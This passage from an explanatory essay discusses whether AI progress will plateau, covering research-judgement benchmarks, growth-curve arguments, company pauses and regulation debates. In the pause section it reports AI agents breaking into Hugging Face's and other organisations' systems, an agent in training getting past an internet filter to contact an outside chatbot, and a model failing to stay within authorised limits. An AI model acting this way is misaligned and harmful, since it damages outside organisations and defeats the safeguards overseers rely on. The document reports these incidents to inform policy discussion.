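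Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic supplied those figures. Also, choosing well at a given point in a project is easier than finding a good question to start with.

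According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks its own growth curves are unlikely to turn out to be S-curves because it sees no flattening so far. That is a poor reason, because early growth rarely reveals a ceiling. Anthropic's evidence that Claude does more of the research each month is a better reason to expect progress to continue for a while.

### Levelling off by decision

People can also stop a growth curve on purpose. They may do so at a level unrelated to human ability, such as the point where models become dangerous in cyberattacks.

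In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own models breached outside organisations. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. It did so after an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had better safeguards.

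A pause of a few weeks hardly shows on a chart that covers years. A long pause by a single company might not change the overall curve much either, because its rivals could continue. In June, Anthropic called for a way, verifiable by several companies and countries, to slow or pause development. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought a pause by one laboratory alone would simply change who leads.

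In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a wider slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman also favoured a slower pace, but he and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies could manage this themselves, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to have independent evaluators check that their models are safe. President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

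Opponents of a slowdown also argue that it would delay advances in medicine and climate science. Genewein and colleagues take that concern seriously, but they see competition between countries as the larger obstacle, because a government that restrains its own companies may lose economic and military power to one that doesn't. They think a serious accident could nonetheless make further development politically or legally impossible.

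On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Local opposition may be a firmer limit for now. Cunningham and colleagues note that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Release decisions can make progress appear to stop when it hasn't. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If companies keep their best models to themselves, a chart of public models will level off while the unreleased ones continue to improve.
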